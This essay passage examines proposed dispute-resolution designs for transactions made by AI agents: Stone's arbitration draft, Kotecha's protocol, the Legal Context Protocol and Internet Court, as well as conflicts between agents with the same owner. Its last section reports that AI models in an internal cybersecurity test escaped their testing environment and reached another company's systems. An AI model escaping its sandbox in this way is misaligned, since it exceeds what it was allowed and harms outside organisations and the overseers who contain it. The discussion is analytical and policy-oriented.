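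The mediator presents its plan as an argument, a chain of steps from known facts to a conclusion. If both agents reject it, the mediator records their reasons and starts another round. If only one rejects it, the agents negotiate changes. The process fails when the mediator has no plan and neither agent offers anything new, so an agent that wants a solution has to keep disclosing information. A cautious agent can start by offering the possessions it values least.

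A mediator like this could help with the customer list by matching the retailer's need for one region before Friday with the data firm's cheap, looser routine. But the design avoids much of the difficulty by assuming that the agents believe whatever the mediator tells them and that the mediator gives away anything it owns. Nothing in the algorithm rewards honesty. Trescak and colleagues also assume that everyone uses words the same way, though they note that real negotiators may not and suggest agreeing on vocabulary first. Doing so would settle most of the dispute over "duplicates".

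### A hotel in the wrong Portland

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, Stone's draft from the opening section, uses arbitration instead. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Posting a draft does not mean the IETF endorses it, and drafts expire after six months at most. Stone proposed the first version as a standard in April 2026, but the September version is only informational.

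Stone illustrates the procedure with a small business that sends its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The business means Portland, Oregon, but the order doesn't name a state, and the agent books a room in Portland, Maine.

The business consented to arbitration when it deployed the agent, by signing a statement that names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. The agent's credentials include a fingerprint of this statement, a short code computed from the exact text. Changing any character in the text changes the code. The business can replace the statement later, but the old version still governs purchases already under way, so the business can't change the rules for a booking that has already gone wrong.

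While the agent works, a program records its steps. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. A later ruling goes into a record linked to this chain and overrides the delivery record without changing it.

Code then settles the questions it can check, such as whether the chain is intact and whether the agent's credentials were still valid. The hotel booking passes these checks. The log proves that the agent booked a room in Portland, but it does not prove that the booking satisfied the contract. This distinction is the draft's central point.

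An order can narrow the gap with acceptance criteria, which are tests a program can run on the delivery. A test for "Oregon" in the hotel's address would have caught the mistake, but the business wrote no tests, so the case goes to arbitrators. A random draw that anyone can verify selects them from the pool. AI arbitrators have four hours to decide disputes over purchases of up to $1,000, and human arbitrators have 24 hours to decide disputes over larger ones.

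The panel finds that the agent's reading was reasonable but that the business meant Oregon. It returns $175 from escrow to the buyer and gives the seller $75. The buyer also gets back half of its $25 filing fee, so its total cost is $87.50. Panels in similar cases must cite this ruling or explain why theirs differs, which should make rulings more consistent.

Parts of the draft conflict. In one passage, a dispute ends automatically if the delivery passes every test, but in another, a delivery that passes but is useless goes to the arbitrators. If the retailer's only test was that no two rows be identical, the data firm would get paid under the first rule, while the retailer would get a hearing under the second. The draft also says in one place that the buyer gets a refund if the arbitrators miss their deadline, but elsewhere recommends holding the money and appointing new arbitrators. Holding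 the money is safer, because an automatic refund would reward a buyer for overloading the panel.

Stone warns that meeting a target of settling more than 90% of disputes by code depends on how well principals write their tests. The draft came out of a brainstorming session with a panel of nine agents. One agent put the chance that a typical order has adequate tests at 35–45%, and another put it at 25%. These are guesses, and the draft calls for a 90-day pilot before general release.

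### Who can bring a case

In Stone's draft, only principals have standing to bring a case. An agent that notices a problem can send its principal a warning, as the hotel agent does, but the warning lapses if the principal doesn't act on it within 72 hours, or 14 days for larger purchases. Stone bases this on the legal view that an agent carries out a transaction without becoming a party to it.

The rule works for agents that exist for only one task, because the principal is still there to pay or collect and has a reputation to protect. But it brings back the human review that automation was supposed to remove. If a firm's agents make 10,000 purchases a day and 1% go wrong, someone has to consider 100 warnings, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. The firm can appoint a delegate, such as a compliance team, to file on its behalf, but someone still has to review the warnings.

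The filing fee is a mild deterrent. A buyer that wins a full refund on the hotel gets $250 and its $25 fee back, while one that loses a frivolous case forfeits the fee. If *p* is the chance of winning, filing pays when

250*p* ≥ 25(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is at least 1/11, about 9%. In Ng and Shen's simulated market, a victim needed a chance of at least 50% or 60%, depending on whether it recovered its fee. Stone's fee is therefore much less likely to discourage honest victims, but it will also let through more weak claims.

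To prevent harassment, Stone also proposes limiting each principal's filings to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. Taken literally, this would bar a business with fewer than 200 transactions in that period from filing, which might include the business in the hotel example. A firm with 1% of its transactions failing could file complaints about only half of those failures.

### Three other designs

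Kotecha's draft Agentic Dispute Protocol lets AI agents file claims and submit evidence themselves, although each claim also names the organisations behind the agents. The parties agree beforehand to use arbitration, mediation, a technical expert's decision or some combination of these. In the draft's example, a panel of two AI judges and one human awards $5,000 because a service responded more slowly than the agreed 200 milliseconds.

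If the respondent doesn't answer, the dispute service may decide against it by default. An agent that has shut down after finishing its task can't answer, so its owner would need another system to watch for claims.

Kotecha's company, Consulate, claims to run the protocol's "first production deployment", but the draft gives no results from it. A sample entry for an AI arbitrator lists 15,420 completed cases, but the figure only illustrates the format. The draft may not have had much review, since it refers to a "Federal Dispute Act", apparently meaning the Federal Arbitration Act. It had an expiry date of 17 April 2026.

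The Legal Context Protocol provides a record of the terms of a transaction, but leaves any dispute for others to decide. The American Arbitration Association and the blockchain company Integra Ledger launched it in June 2026, with Google, IBM and others as founding contributors. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the buyer's agent downloads the seller's terms before it pays and checks them against a fingerprint the seller quoted. The payment record includes that fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about which terms applied, either can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the one in the payment record.

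Four Pillars, a crypto research firm that may hold investments in projects it covers, describes a purchase that shows the need for such a record. A company's agent buys training data from a supplier in India, and half the files are corrupted. The company can prove that it paid, but not which terms applied, whether the supplier has changed them since, or which country's law governs the sale.

The Legal Context Protocol requires only that a seller publish the web address of its terms. Fingerprints, signatures and links to dispute services are optional. According to the protocol's *Level 4* documentation, checking deliveries before or around the time of payment suits large numbers of cheap purchases, because disputing them afterwards would cost too much.

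The association says the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. It would show that the retailer's order said "duplicates", but not what the word meant. Adoption is also uncertain. Four Pillars points out that nothing compels sellers to take part, and that they bear the cost now but benefit only in the occasional dispute.

Internet Court, by contrast, issues verdicts. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that the GenLayer Foundation and 26 other companies launched it on 10 July 2026. The parties write a statement for the court to judge, along with guidelines and a definition of what counts as evidence. Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026), a directory entry from March 2026, explains that a case ends immediately if both parties agree on the outcome. Otherwise, a jury of different language models examines the evidence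 and finds for one party or neither.

A jury with only those three options can't award the retailer $80 or split the hotel money 70–30 unless the parties find a way to write such outcomes into the agreement. To do that, they would have to foresee the dispute quite well.

GenLayer's *Building Trust Infrastructure for The AI Age* promises justice that is "instant, impartial, and accessible to all". The head of GenLayer Labs, which built the underlying system, told Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* that resolving a $10,000 dispute might cost only a few cents. Both claims come from promoters, and the documented use is modest. In March 2026 the tool ran on a test network, and Heurist's directory listed four installations. Forbes Hrvatska mentions the social platform Collective Memory, which uses GenLayer to assess disputed images, but this differs considerably from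 settling a contract dispute between two firms.

| | Who decides | Whom the decision binds | What it can enforce | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stone's draft** | An AI or human panel | Principals that signed beforehand | Release, refund or division of escrow | None; a pilot must come first |
| **Kotecha's draft** | AI or human neutrals | Parties to a prior agreement; in mediation, only those that settle | A signed award, with automatic payment if the parties arrange it | A live service, according to its author |
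| **Legal Context Protocol** | Whoever the terms name | Parties that accept the terms | Nothing by itself | A published specification, but no reported dispute |
| **Internet Court** | Several language models | Parties to an agreement made on the system | Release of funds the system holds | Disputed images on one platform |

### When the agents have one owner

All four designs assume that the two sides have different owners. But agents with the same owner can also work against each other, such as the dozens that a telephone company may run on its own network. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, deals mainly with conflicts between such agents over incompatible actions.

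Some of these conflicts are visible in the agents' instructions. One agent may have to keep a cell's data rate below 5 megabits per second while another has to keep it above 8. No plan can satisfy both, so a coordinator must refuse one instruction or give the other priority. Other goals, such as more bandwidth and lower cost, conflict only partly, and the coordinator can look for a balance. When the result depends on which of two agents changes a device first, the solution is to set the order of their actions. An agent's plan may also conflict with a fixed setting, which can't be negotiated, so the system needs a rule for which takes precedence.

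The hardest conflicts appear only when the agents act. For example, one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and another's power-saving feature cancels the gain. In another example, the operator gives more capacity to a service that needs very fast responses. The radio agent takes capacity from a neighbouring service within a fraction of a second. The agent that reroutes traffic needs seconds or minutes to adjust, but the admissions agent is already letting in more users. The neighbouring service temporarily misses its targets, although every agent did its job correctly.

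Janz and colleagues recommend setting limits for each service in advance, then choosing a joint plan and testing it in a simulation of the network. If the plan still fails, the system returns to its last good configuration and alerts a person. In one of their methods, which they call "imperative arbitration", the coordinator gives orders to agents that never agreed to be bound, so it isn't arbitration in the sense used here.

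Agents with the same owner have much less to bargain over. Suppose extra capacity earns one service $500 but causes $300 in penalties on the neighbouring service. An operator that runs both would use the capacity and keep $200. If two firms ran the services, the first would have to pay the second between $300 and $500, and they might disagree over the amount. Fining one of the single operator's agents would only move money between that operator's own accounts, unless the fine changed how the agent behaved next time.

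Incentive problems return when agents work across different parts of a network, perhaps for different owners. For agents that persist and learn, Janz and colleagues cite research suggesting that monitoring for cheating doesn't deter it. On this account, structural changes such as binding commitments or competition among providers do remove the incentive to cheat.

### Missing authority and payments that can't be reversed

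A signed record of a purchase doesn't show whether the agent had authority to make it. Four Pillars describes an agent that buys access to a cloud service within a spending limit. The buyer needs one record of what it allowed the agent to do and another of the terms the agent accepted. The Legal Context Protocol supplies only the record of the terms, so the record of the agent's authority has to come from a separate payment or authorisation system.

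Even a valid authorisation may not reflect what the principal wanted. Stone lists among the remaining risks an order that a compromised or confused model wrote for a principal who never intended it. The draft partly protects large purchases and calls the problem unsolved for smaller ones. Long chains of delegation make the problem worse. If the retailer's agent hires a second agent, which hires the data firm, the retailer may have trouble showing where its instruction about duplicates was lost.

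If a firm dissolves during a dispute, Stone's draft halts the case and refunds the buyer by default. A seller that had done the work properly would then lose its payment without a ruling on the work.

Dispute procedures matter most when payments can't be reversed. Escrow secures compliance only up to the amount it holds. Stone's draft holds the money for seven days on purchases of up to $1,000 and for 21 days on larger ones, or longer if a dispute is still open. For the simplest transactions, in which payment and delivery happen together, it allows no time for a dispute. A buyer that discovers a month later that its data is corrupted would have to pursue the seller in some other way.

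A blockchain payment can't be reversed. If Internet Court released money on a mistaken verdict, the loser would have to find the recipient and either persuade it to return the money or ask a court to order it to. Delaying payment until the appeal period ends would help, but honest sellers would also wait longer to be paid.

### Reaching a human

Under Stone's draft, the losing party gets one appeal. In the hotel case, that party would have 12 hours to file and would pay $37.50. Five arbitrators from another part of the pool would hear the appeal, and their ruling would be final. The draft adds legal review to appeals only for larger purchases, so a small case might never reach a human judge.

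Cost is the obvious reason. If one AI ruling in ten sent the whole $250 to the wrong side, a reviewer who caught every error would correct an average of $25 per case, which wouldn't buy much of an arbitrator's time. Human arbitrators wouldn't earn much under Stone's draft either. Three of them sharing the fee of 2% of the price would get about $13 each for a $2,000 dispute, unless forfeited filing fees added to it.

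Checking a sample of rulings takes less work than reviewing every one. Stone suggests regular audits by an independent panel, mainly to detect collusion among arbitrators. These audits could also show whether the models keep misreading the same kind of order, though they would protect future parties more than the one that has already lost.

Internet Court's promoters also have reason to offer an appeal. Pulzo's *Nace Internet Court* cites research in which language models got about 90% of Polymarket resolutions right but had trouble predicting which cases would be controversial, and suggests that the system therefore needs robust appeals and perhaps human oversight in exceptional cases. Appeal to a human may also matter for enforcement, since it is unclear whether courts would uphold an award that no person approved. Stone cautions that following the protocol doesn't guarantee that a court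 will send a dispute to arbitration.

### Private settlement of public incidents

These procedures all begin with an agreement, but an agent can also harm an organisation that has never dealt with its owner. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies had not agreed beforehand to arbitrate such an event, so they could use mediation or arbitration only if both agreed afterwards.

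JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* argues that mediation suits disputes in which one company's AI system escapes and reaches another company's systems. JAMS has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it provides mediators and arbitrators, but its argument addresses real weaknesses of lawsuits. Only a few engineers on each side may understand what happened, and damages for one escape don't prevent the next. In joint sessions with neutral experts, the companies could agree on what happened without publishing trade secrets, then commit to safer tests and to notifying each other when one company's systems reach the other's. They could do this while they were still willing to cooperate, instead of after years of litigation.

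JAMS acknowledges the objection that a private settlement suits the two companies at the public's expense. Other developers may run similar tests without learning from the failure, and people whose data was exposed would have no say in the settlement. JAMS accepts that mediation can't replace forensic investigations, mandatory reports to regulators or the rights of third parties. When the public needs an authoritative finding, a court, a regulator or an independent investigation has to provide it.

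The diamond dealers' club could keep awards secret because a paid debt mattered mainly to the two dealers, but an escape from a test environment matters to every organisation that the next escaped system might reach. The two companies could still settle compensation and future precautions in private while investigators established the facts for the public. The investigators would need their own access to the logs, because a mediator who had promised confidentiality couldn't hand over what the companies had said.
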